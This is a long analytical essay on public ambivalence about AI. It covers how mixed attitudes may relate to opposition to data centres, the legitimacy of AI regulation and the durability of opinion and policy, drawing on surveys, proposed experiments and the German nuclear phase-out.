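Nearly four in five opponents of a local data centre had used AI in the past month, and about a third were heavy users. Heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI than non-users but almost as likely to oppose a local data centre. Among heavy users, 60% opposed one and 29% expected AI to affect the country negatively, so at least 31% opposed one without expecting a negative effect on the country.

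Many AI users also strongly oppose a local data centre. Among all adults, 44% strongly opposed one. Even if that group included every non-user, at least 23% of adults would be AI users who strongly opposed one. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) found that in May, 73.4% of adults used AI at least monthly and 62.2% opposed building more data centres in the country, so at least 35.6% did both.

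Joan could therefore be torn about her chatbot and still firmly oppose the data centre. But these polls can't show how many opponents are like her, because an opponent who uses AI isn't necessarily ambivalent about it. Tom, for example, might join the same protest and have only praise for his own chatbot. None of the polls combined split questions about people's own AI use with a question about data centres, and none measured AI guilt.

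Polls also record how people answer an interviewer, but a backlash depends on what they do unprompted. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, Krugman describes students loudly booing a graduation speaker who heralded the coming of AI. Some of those students may have used chatbots themselves. No study appears to have measured whether ambivalence or guilt predicts joining this kind of public opposition.

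Guilt could plausibly make people either more or less likely to oppose AI publicly. One user who feels guilty about energy use might campaign against a data centre to make amends, while another might decide not to for fear of looking like a hypocrite.

How much people think they know could also matter. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that few Americans say they know a lot about data centres. If Wallace and colleagues' finding applies here, mixed views should predict action about as well as one-sided views do.

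Researchers could test this in a town where a company has applied to build a data centre. Before the planning hearing, they could ask a random sample of residents to rate the good and bad sides of their own AI use and of the proposed building, how guilty they feel, and how much they think they know. With permission, they could then check who signed a petition, spoke at the hearing or wrote to the planners. If people who are torn about their own AI use take part as often as people who reject AI altogether, the backlash includes both groups. If torn users oppose the building in the survey but rarely act, polls would overstate how actively they will resist.

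## What ambivalence predicts about the legitimacy of regulation

If the planners approve the data centre after the hearing, Joan may think they made the wrong decision and still accept that it was theirs to make. Regulatory legitimacy is this acceptance that a body has the right to make a rule, even one people dislike. A government relies on it most when a rule is unpopular, because people who dislike a rule need another reason to follow it.

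Pollsters often report "support for regulation" without separating three kinds of support:

| What a person may support | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Regulating AI in some way | Does AI need regulation? |
| A particular rule | Do you support a law that requires labels on AI-written text? |
| A regulator's right to decide | Whatever you think of this law, did parliament have the right to pass it? |

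Joan might answer yes, no and yes. She wants limits on AI and thinks labels would only embarrass small charities, but she believes parliament has the right to require them.

### Wanting regulation and choosing a rule

Most people want some regulation of AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, people in all seven countries agreed on average that AI requires regulation. In an Annenberg survey of Americans, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*. *California AI Compass* reports that 70% of Californians want strong, enforceable AI laws.

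*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people considered current EU regulation adequate. People who took an interest in AI knew more about EU regulation, but this did not directly make them want more of it.

Brookings' *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation* notes that an overwhelming majority of Americans want AI carefully managed, but they disagree about how to regulate specific uses.

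Lundgren and Tallberg studied such choices with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

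Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, but they chose government proposals only about 3 points more often than those from firms. These gaps include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim or the same author. The published figures imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time when the aims differed, and government about 53% of the time when the authors differed. For the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between government and firms, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms in general.

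Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules matching public preferences are more likely to win trust and compliance. That is plausible, but their experiment measured only preferences. It can't show whether people would accept a rule they had voted against, which is the test of legitimacy.

### Wanting rules from a government one doesn't trust

Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) concludes that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do so. In their review, Dreksler and colleagues similarly found broad support for governing AI but only low to middling trust in governments and companies to do it well.

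Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of Americans who have little or no confidence in each of two groups. Its figures for each party include people who lean towards that party.

| Little or no confidence in… | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
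| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Many Democrats must therefore want more regulation from a government they don't trust to regulate well. If 77% say it has done too little and 74% lack confidence in it, at least 51% hold both views. The same calculation for Republicans gives a minimum of 14%. Both minimums are rough because they combine an Annenberg survey with a Pew one.

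People can lack confidence in a regulator and still accept its right to decide. The changes between 2024 and 2026 also suggest that Pew's question measures something less stable than legitimacy. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that time, and Democrats lost confidence while Republicans gained it. Many respondents were probably judging the people in office, whereas someone who accepts the government's right to regulate should accept it whichever party is in power.

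Question wording may matter too. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or no trust in it. That is much less distrust than in either survey about the US government, perhaps because "the U.S." makes people think of the country as well as its current leaders.

None of these polls asked respondents whether the government has the right to make AI rules they dislike. The available figures on trust are therefore only a rough guide to legitimacy.

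### Who supports using AI and who supports governing it

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It asked separately whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether it should be "regulated by the government". It also asked whether respondents supported the use of AI and how much they thought it would benefit them and society.

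People who expected more benefit from AI were much more likely to support its use, but this expectation made little difference to their views on governing it. Wider values mattered more, including individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. When the researchers removed the direct effects of these values from their statistical model, it explained 8% of the variation in support for government regulation, down from 20%.

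Someone who is wary of AI may not want the government to regulate it. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI and were less keen on its use, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. People in cities, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs were keener on both AI and its regulation.

The researchers also surveyed 425 students who were finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom worked in technology. These students supported careful management more strongly than the public did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The two groups hardly differed on regulation by the government, so naming the regulator changed how they compared.

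The wording of the question may also explain why Lundgren and Tallberg's results look different. They found that support for regulation rose with age and had no clear relationship with political ideology or trust in government. But they asked whether "AI requires regulation" without naming a regulator, so a conservative who distrusts the government could agree with industry standards in mind. The two surveys also took place more than four years apart, and one covered seven countries, so the wording is only one possible reason.

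### Trust in institutions and views of AI

In the World Values Survey data, Flanders and Nungsari found only partial support for the idea that people who trust their institutions are more relaxed about AI. Their measure of institutional legitimacy combines confidence in institutions with beliefs that corruption is low and elections are fair, so it is closer to a measure of trust than of whether people accept a particular regulator's right to make a rule.

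People with higher scores viewed AI more favourably in some of the groups with similar values, including "religious social traditionalists" and "secular moderate pluralists", but other groups showed no clear relationship. The differences between groups are uncertain, because most did not reappear when the researchers formed the groups in other ways. For some individual questions, the relationship was reversed. In the model that combined all countries, people with more confidence in government than their compatriots could be less favourable to AI.

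Flanders and Nungsari discuss two reasons why the relationship between trust in institutions and attitudes toward AI might vary. People who trust institutions may welcome AI because they expect those institutions to control it, while those who distrust institutions may welcome it as a replacement for corrupt or incompetent officials. The survey had no questions about what role people wanted AI to play, so it can't show how common either reason is. It also had no questions about regulation, so a favourable view of AI in a country with trusted institutions is no evidence that people there would accept AI rules.

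### Two hypotheses about torn people

Any AI rule will affect many people who both use AI and worry about it. In a December 2025 survey by Navigator Research, 77% of Americans used AI and 70% were concerned about its increasing use, so at least 47% did both. Some of them are probably torn about AI. There are two opposing predictions about how torn people will respond to rules.

The first, which could be called the reassurance hypothesis, is that people who feel torn about AI readily accept rules because rules let them keep its benefits with less worry. If the law required labels on AI-written text, Joan could save her hour without deceiving Peter.

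The objection hypothesis predicts that ambivalent people do not accept regulation because any rule conflicts with one side of their view. Joan might resent the label for exposing her and also complain that it does nothing to stop her writing from getting worse.

Ambivalence may also make no difference to support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of regulation, while O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that expected benefits had little effect. If both results hold, an ambivalent person should want regulation about as much as a critic who sees the same risks and no benefits.

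The results of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also count against the objection hypothesis, which implies that people who value AI resent limits on it. But people can easily favour regulation in general when no rule threatens anything they do, and those who see large benefits might object once a rule affects their own chatbot.

Neither study can test the hypotheses directly. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about benefits but had no matching question about harms. Lundgren and Tallberg's question about risk was bipolar, so answers to it don't distinguish ambivalent people from indifferent ones.

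Researchers can distinguish ambivalent people from indifferent ones in a national survey. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) used latent class analysis on 2,700 Americans' answers about the risks and benefits of AI. They found an ambivalent group that saw high risks and high benefits, and an indifferent group that saw little of either. Of the other three groups, one was negative, one was slightly positive, and one saw moderate risks and moderate benefits. Comparing how such groups respond to the same rule would be an inexpensive first test.

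### Evidence from the pandemic

No study appears to have tested either hypothesis on AI. The closest evidence is about COVID-19. *Ambivalence and Self-Reported Adherence to Recommendations to Reduce the Spread of COVID-19* (Schneider, Dorrough and Frank, 2021) reports two studies with 691 participants in Germany and the United States. People who were more ambivalent about the recommendations said they followed them less, but those who were more ambivalent about the pandemic as a whole said they followed them more.

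Both hypotheses could therefore be right, since mixed feelings about AI might make people welcome a rule, while mixed feelings about the rule itself might make them ignore it.

The evidence for the first half of this idea is weak. The researchers calculated ambivalence about the pandemic from ratings of hope and worry. In the German study, hopeful people followed the recommendations more, and so did worried people. People who were both hopeful and worried did not follow them more than these two effects combined would predict, and if anything followed them slightly less. The apparent effect of ambivalence may therefore be the sum of two simpler effects, as Locke and Braun found for other behaviour.

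In another American sample of 615 people, those who were ambivalent about keeping their distance from others were again slightly less inclined to do it, but ambivalence about the pandemic made no detectable difference. The questionnaire had a question about fear instead of worry, and only about half of the participants answered it.

The comparison with AI is also loose. Hardly anyone enjoyed the pandemic, so the positive side of people's attitude was hope that it would end well, whereas Joan's positive view of her chatbot is about something she wants to keep. Participants also reported whether they followed health advice, which they might have done to avoid infection, whatever they thought of the government's right to give it. The studies are fairly good evidence that people comply less with measures they feel torn about, but they provide almost no evidence about legitimacy.

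If ambivalence weakens the link between attitudes and behaviour, ambivalent people's approval of a rule may also be a poor predictor of whether they follow it. Joan could support a law requiring labels on AI-written text and still leave the label off a letter she was embarrassed to have written with AI.

### An experiment that would test both hypotheses

The random variation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is a good model, but a test of legitimacy should present people with a decision that a regulator has already made. The experiment could work as follows:

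1. In a first survey, people rate how good (P) and how bad (N) their own use of AI is, each from 0 to 6. They also say how torn they feel about it, then rate the good and bad sides of several possible rules.
2. Two weeks later, each person reads about one of two rules, chosen at random. The mild rule requires employees to label AI-written text they send outside their organisation. The strict rule forbids them to send it.
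3. A random half of each group reads that parliament passed the rule after public hearings. The other half reads that parliament passed it after private meetings with AI companies.
4. Everyone answers three separate questions. Do they support the rule? Whatever they think of it, did parliament have the right to make it this way? Would they follow it if nobody checked?
5. People who use AI then do a short paid writing task under the same rule, with a chatbot available. With their permission, the researchers record whether they follow the rule.

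Private meetings are a realistic comparison because many Americans suspect that companies have too much power over politicians. When Navigator Research asked people in April 2026 to choose up to three industries with too much influence on US politics, 34% chose tech and AI companies. Parliament makes the rule in both versions, so any difference in acceptance must come from the process.

The ratings and the rules both concern people's own use of AI, so worries about the country shouldn't make someone like Tom look torn.

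The table shows invented averages for how far four groups accept parliament's right to make the rule, from 0 to 6.

| Group | Ratings (P, N) | Reassurance | Objection | Being torn makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | (5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Critics | (1, 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Indifferent | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Torn | (5, 5) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Torn people accept the rule more than fans do in every column, so comparing only these two groups would seem to confirm the reassurance hypothesis even if it were false. A better test uses all four groups:

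(torn + indifferent) − (fans + critics)

The result is 1 under the reassurance hypothesis, −1 under the objection hypothesis and 0 if being torn makes no difference. Researchers can use everyone's exact ratings by adding |P − N| to a regression on P and N. The coefficient on |P − N| should be negative under the reassurance hypothesis and positive under the objection hypothesis.

This test needs a large sample. Suppose 4,000 people take part, of whom 400 are torn, 1,000 are fans, 1,400 are critics and 1,200 are indifferent, and acceptance has a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group. The margin of error for the result is then about 0.2 points. It doubles to about 0.4 within each of the four combinations of rule and process, still small enough to detect an effect of 1 point.

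The researchers should analyse the mild and strict rules separately. If people who are torn about AI reject only the strict rule, they may just be defending a tool they like. The objection hypothesis predicts that they will be reluctant to accept the mild rule too. The first survey's ratings of the rules would also show whether mixed feelings about a rule have the opposite effect to mixed feelings about AI, as the pandemic studies suggest.

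Researchers also need those earlier ratings to identify people who dislike the rule, because learning about the process may change who opposes it in the second survey. If public hearings persuade the mildest opponents, a group selected from the second survey will include only the more hostile ones, and the hearings could seem to reduce acceptance.

Suppose people who disliked the rule still dislike it after reading about the hearings, but are more willing to say that parliament had the right to make it. The hearings would then have increased the rule's legitimacy. If they also come to support the rule, the hearings may simply have made it more popular. The writing task would show whether either change affects what people do when they could break the rule unnoticed.

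## What ambivalence predicts about the durability of opinion and policy

Suppose parliament requires labels on AI-written text and Joan supports the rule. A month later she hears of a charity that lost a grant after labelling its application, and she turns against the rule. The law may still last for decades. Policy durability is how long a policy survives changes of government, events and opinion, and it can differ greatly from how long people keep the opinions they held when the policy began.

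### Why mixed attitudes might be easier to change

Joan already half agrees with most arguments for and against AI. Someone who wants to change her mind only has to get her to give one side more weight, whereas Tom would have to accept that something he enjoys without reservation is bad for him. This suggests that torn people are easier to persuade. Jonas and colleagues predicted the opposite in a 2000 review, because a torn person has already considered the persuader's point.

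Joan's answers could also change without anybody persuading her. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people hold opposing thoughts on many issues and answer survey questions from whichever come to mind. Suppose Joan has five good and five bad thoughts about her chatbot, three of them come to mind at random, and she answers with the majority. She will say "good" half the time, so her answers to two surveys will differ 50% of the time. For someone with seven good thoughts and three bad ones, the two answers will differ 30% of the time, even though neither person's attitude has changed. If split questions prompted Joan to think through each side in turn, her two ratings might hardly change.

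The psychologists Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner tested stability and persuasion in 2000, using attitudes to low-fat diets. Ambivalent attitudes were about as stable over time as one-sided ones. But when hospital workers received a message in favour of low-fat diets, the more ambivalent workers were more persuaded.

Tests of persuasion can mislead because most people already favour low-fat diets. Someone who gives these diets the top rating can't become more favourable, but a torn person in the middle of the scale can. A fair test therefore compares torn and indifferent people who start from the same overall rating, and it includes messages both for and against the diets.

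Later research has not settled whether ambivalent attitudes are less stable. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol describe the support for a link as mixed and examine ambivalence together with certainty. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* gives a reason to study the two together. In three experiments, researchers manipulated people's certainty about their attitudes. Greater certainty made people with one-sided attitudes harder to persuade but made ambivalent people easier to persuade.

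That result is less odd than it sounds, since a person can be sure that both sides have good arguments. It also means that pollsters can't identify durable opinions just by asking people how sure they are. Joan and Tom might both say they are "very sure", yet a good argument might move Joan more than Tom.

### Unpredictable answers about abortion

In 1995 the political scientists R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm looked for ambivalence in answers that people gave only once. They used questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, about whether abortion should be legal in seven situations, including rape, danger to the woman's health, poverty and "any reason". Many people believe both that life is sacred and that women should control their own bodies. Alvarez and Brehm reasoned that the answers of people who hold both values strongly would be hard to predict.

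An ordinary statistical model estimates which way a person leans. Theirs, called a heteroskedastic probit, also estimates how widely the answers of similar people spread around that lean:

probability of "yes" = Φ(lean ÷ spread)

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. The lean depends on factors such as a person's values and religion. The spread is e^(g × conflict), so it is 1 for someone with no conflict between values, and it grows with conflict if g is positive. In an invented example, two people both have a lean of 1. The person with a spread of 1 has an 84% probability of answering "yes", while the person with a spread of 2 has a 69% probability, which is closer to a coin toss. Alvarez and Brehm found that answers about abortion became less predictable as the two values came into conflict.

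The weakness is that researchers see only "yes" or "no". A lean of 0.5 with a spread of 1 also gives 69%, so the model can distinguish weak support from conflicted support only if the researcher has correctly specified what affects each. Leaving out something important, such as whether a person knows someone who has had an abortion, could make answers look unpredictable when they are not. R Documentation's *AbortionAmbivalence* lists two later reanalyses of the data, one on the accuracy of the calculations and one on how to interpret the model. Because each person answered once, the study shows that conflicted people are hard to predict, but not that they change their minds.

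Answers can also be unpredictable because people know too little. More information should make these people's answers easier to predict, but it won't do so for people whose values conflict. Alvarez and Brehm (1997), in *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?*, applied the approach to four racial policies and concluded that the variation came from uncertainty rather than ambivalence. An issue can therefore be as morally charged as abortion without making people ambivalent.

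We can't assume that opinions about AI are more like opinions about abortion than opinions about racial policy. If they vary mainly because people like Joan's mother know little about AI, they may settle as those people learn more. If they vary because people like Joan see real good and real harm, experience may leave them as unsettled as before. A survey with split questions and a short knowledge test could compare these explanations by checking whether the opinions of well-informed people who give high ratings on both sides are still hard to predict.

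### Escaping the conflict by taking a side

*In two minds* (Webb, 2025) offers a theory of how ambivalence can lead to polarisation. Mixed evaluations can lead people to reason carefully, but feeling torn is unpleasant, and people can also escape it by exaggerating one evaluation until they hold a rigid, one-sided position. Webb calls this attitude amplification and proposes that too much information, stress about having to decide, and social stigma in public debate make it more likely.

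All three could apply to Joan. She reads contradictory articles about AI every week, her employer wants a decision on chatbots by Friday, and a friend says that only frauds use them. She might decide that the friend is a snob and that her writing was never much good, or she might cancel her subscription and start warning others. Either way, she would be changing her evaluations, which Buttlar and colleagues call problem-focused coping.

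This theory is compatible with the finding that ambivalent people are easier to persuade. Joan may be easy to persuade while she is torn, then become very hard to persuade once she has taken a side. Measuring her opinion only once, before or after that change, would be a misleading guide to how durable it is.

When torn people take sides, though, the population polarises only if some move towards AI and others move away from it. If nearly all the stigma falls on people who use AI, most may move away from it, and the country will become more negative without becoming more divided. Webb offers propositions for others to test, so the theory is so far a reason to look for this pattern, not evidence that it is happening.

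### What Pew's trend shows

The longest comparable American series comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Survey | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | Concerned per excited person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% | 2.1 |
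| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% | 2.5 |
| August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% | 5.2 |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 4.6 |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% | 5.0 |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% | 5.8 |

Roser sums up the change as a rise in the ratio of concerned to excited people from about two to one to more than five to one. Nearly all of that rise happened between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after ChatGPT came out. Concern was as common in 2026 as in 2023. The ratio still rose from 5.2 to 5.8 because the excited share fell by one point, which is a large change when the share is only 10%.

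A change of method is unlikely to explain the jump. The surveys just before and after it used the same wording and were conducted entirely online. Pew's different wording, which asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", was from 2021, and Pew added some telephone interviews only after both surveys.

The excited share halved while the concerned share rose by 15 points. These totals do not look like polarisation, because both shares should have grown if torn people had been splitting into two camps.

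The overall trend has been flat since 2023, but opinion within the parties has shifted. Pew Research Center published the figures up to 2025, and Roser gives those for 2026, again including people who lean towards each party.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | higher than Democrats | 59% | 50% | 49% |

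Democrats' concern rose by 10 points after 2023 and Republicans' fell by 10, so the national figure barely moved. Republicans were 13 points more concerned than Democrats in 2023, but by 2026 Democrats were 7 points more concerned than Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and stayed at about 45% among conservatives. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports that young adults' concern has also kept rising.

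One possible cause is the change of president in 2025, which may also have changed the parties' confidence in the government to regulate AI. Democrats may also expect to lose more from AI. In an Axios-Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. Neither explanation requires anyone to have been ambivalent. Some of the change could even come from people who switched party but kept the same opinion of AI.

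### How a panel could show who moved

Pew's totals set only loose limits on how many people changed their answer. Between December 2022 and August 2023, concern rose by 14 points and non-response by one, so at least 15% of people must have changed their answer. Everyone could have, if most of the changes cancelled out. The totals also can't show whether ambivalent people changed their answer, because indifferent people choose the middle answer too.

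A panel with split questions could answer both questions. In this invented example, 1,000 people rate the good and bad sides of their own AI use twice, a year apart. Each row shows where one group from the first wave ended up.

| First wave | Positive later | Torn later | Indifferent later | Negative later | Same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (200) | 150 | 35 | 5 | 10 | 75% |
| Torn (250) | 40 | 90 | 10 | 110 | 36% |
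| Indifferent (200) | 10 | 20 | 160 | 10 | 80% |
| Negative (350) | 5 | 20 | 5 | 320 | 91% |
| Total later | 205 | 165 | 180 | 450 | |

A poll with one middle answer might show the positive share almost unchanged at 20%, the middle falling from 45% to 35% and the negative share rising from 35% to 45%. It would show the same shares if the indifferent group had made the torn group's moves and the torn group had made theirs. The panel shows that most of the people who moved were torn, and that they went both ways, though mostly to the negative side.

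Even this table could mislead, because people count as torn only if both their ratings are high, and a careless answer to either question can move them out of the group. Torn people could therefore seem changeable when only their answers are imprecise. Asking some participants the same questions again after a week or two, when few will have changed their minds, would show how much movement to expect from error alone.

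Correlating the two waves creates a different problem, because it can make torn people look less stable than one-sided people even when both groups change equally. Suppose everyone's overall attitude shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If one-sided people's attitudes originally had a standard deviation of 2, because some love AI and others hate it, their two waves will correlate at 0.89. If torn people were bunched near the middle with a standard deviation of 1, theirs will correlate at only 0.71. Researchers should therefore also report the average size of the change.

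A third wave would help to separate the two theories. If torn people are simply easy to move, many who took a side by the second wave should return to being torn or switch sides by the third. If they escaped the conflict by exaggerating one side, the gap between their ratings should have widened, and they should feel less torn and keep their new position. To test persuasion in both directions within the same panel, researchers could randomly assign a third of its members to receive an argument for AI between waves, a third to receive an argument against it, and the rest to receive nothing.

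Some of the data may already exist. Pew Research Center surveys people from a standing panel, and its *Methodology* (2026) reports that 3,488 of the 4,069 members it sampled in June answered. Matching their answers with any they gave in an earlier year would show how many people changed their answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same AI questions in two waves in 2026 but published separate totals for each. The Tübingen panel did follow individuals, but it lost anyone who gave up AI for good.

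Panels have their own bias. Pew's response rate in June was 3% after allowing for people who declined to join its panel or later left it. Pew weights its results, but people who stay in a panel for years may still change their minds more or less often than people who would never join one.

### When opinion fails to change policy

Even a large and stable majority does not always get the policy it wants. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. In the poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

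Gaps between public opinion and policy are common. In 2012, the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies in the American states with majority opinion. States where more people supported a policy were more likely to have it, but the policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that received more public attention.

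Abortion shows how a settled policy can be reversed without the public turning against it. The Supreme Court established a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and overturned that decision in 2022. Cassese, Ondercin and Randall (2025), in *Abortion Attitudes and Polarization in the American Electorate*, describe the two-thirds of Americans who support legal abortion in many or all circumstances as a frustrated majority. They cite earlier research in which intense minorities won against more diffuse, less motivated majorities.

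Ambivalence may affect policy most by keeping people from acting on their opinions. Joan would tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, but she also likes her chatbot, so she may not vote on the issue or write to anyone about it. If many of the 64% are like her, a small, well-funded group with one-sided views could have more influence on policy than they do. This is a conjecture, because the poll did not measure how torn people were. It also conflicts with the data-centre polls, in which many people who use AI strongly opposed having a data centre built nearby.

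Political parties can turn a diffuse worry into a policy. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report that Democrats are making anxiety about AI a campaign theme. Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so either could still gain one. But a policy backed by only one party may last only as long as that party is in power. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025, though public concern about AI was about the same before and after. The next president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas repealing a law takes a vote in Congress.

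### Nuclear power in Germany

Germany's decision to give up nuclear power is a well-documented case of a technology policy that changed with events and then outlasted public support.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002 | A government of Social Democrats and Greens passes a law to phase out nuclear power |
| 2010 | Angela Merkel's government extends the lives of the reactors |
| March 2011 | The Fukushima disaster in Japan |
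| Summer 2011 | Parliament votes to close every reactor by the end of 2022 |
| 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine and energy prices soar; the last three reactors get a few extra months |
| April 2023 | The last three reactors close |

In 2011 the event, public opinion and policy were aligned, and the government reversed its own law within months. In 2023 they were not aligned, and the closures went ahead even though 59% of respondents in an April poll for the broadcaster ARD called the phase-out wrong and 34% called it right.

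Majority opposition could have prevented the policy in 2011, but by 2023 it was too late for a majority to stop it. The operators had spent more than a decade preparing to close, most of the other reactors had already shut, and the Greens, who had opposed nuclear power since their founding, were back in government. The remaining reactors would close unless a new law kept them open.

The ARD question offered only two sides, so it can't show whether the Germans who switched were torn. It is plausible that many had always both feared an accident and valued reliable electricity, and that the energy crisis changed which thought came to mind first. If so, public opinion was always less firm than the law it helped create.

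AI policies will also differ in how hard they are to reverse. Parliament could repeal a labelling rule quickly, and Joan would stop adding labels the next day. A data centre outside her town would remain after residents had changed their minds, along with its power lines, jobs and tax payments. Public opinion at the time of the decision therefore matters more for the data centre than for the labelling rule, even if the same people are equally torn about both.

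Pollsters can also mistake a successful policy for a failing one. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in 1995, after finding that Americans' demand for more spending in an area tended to fall once spending had risen. Demand for "more regulation" of AI could similarly fall after parliament passes a law, because people would have some of what they wanted. To find out whether the law is in danger, pollsters have to ask people whether they want it repealed and whether they would accept repeal if parliament voted for it.
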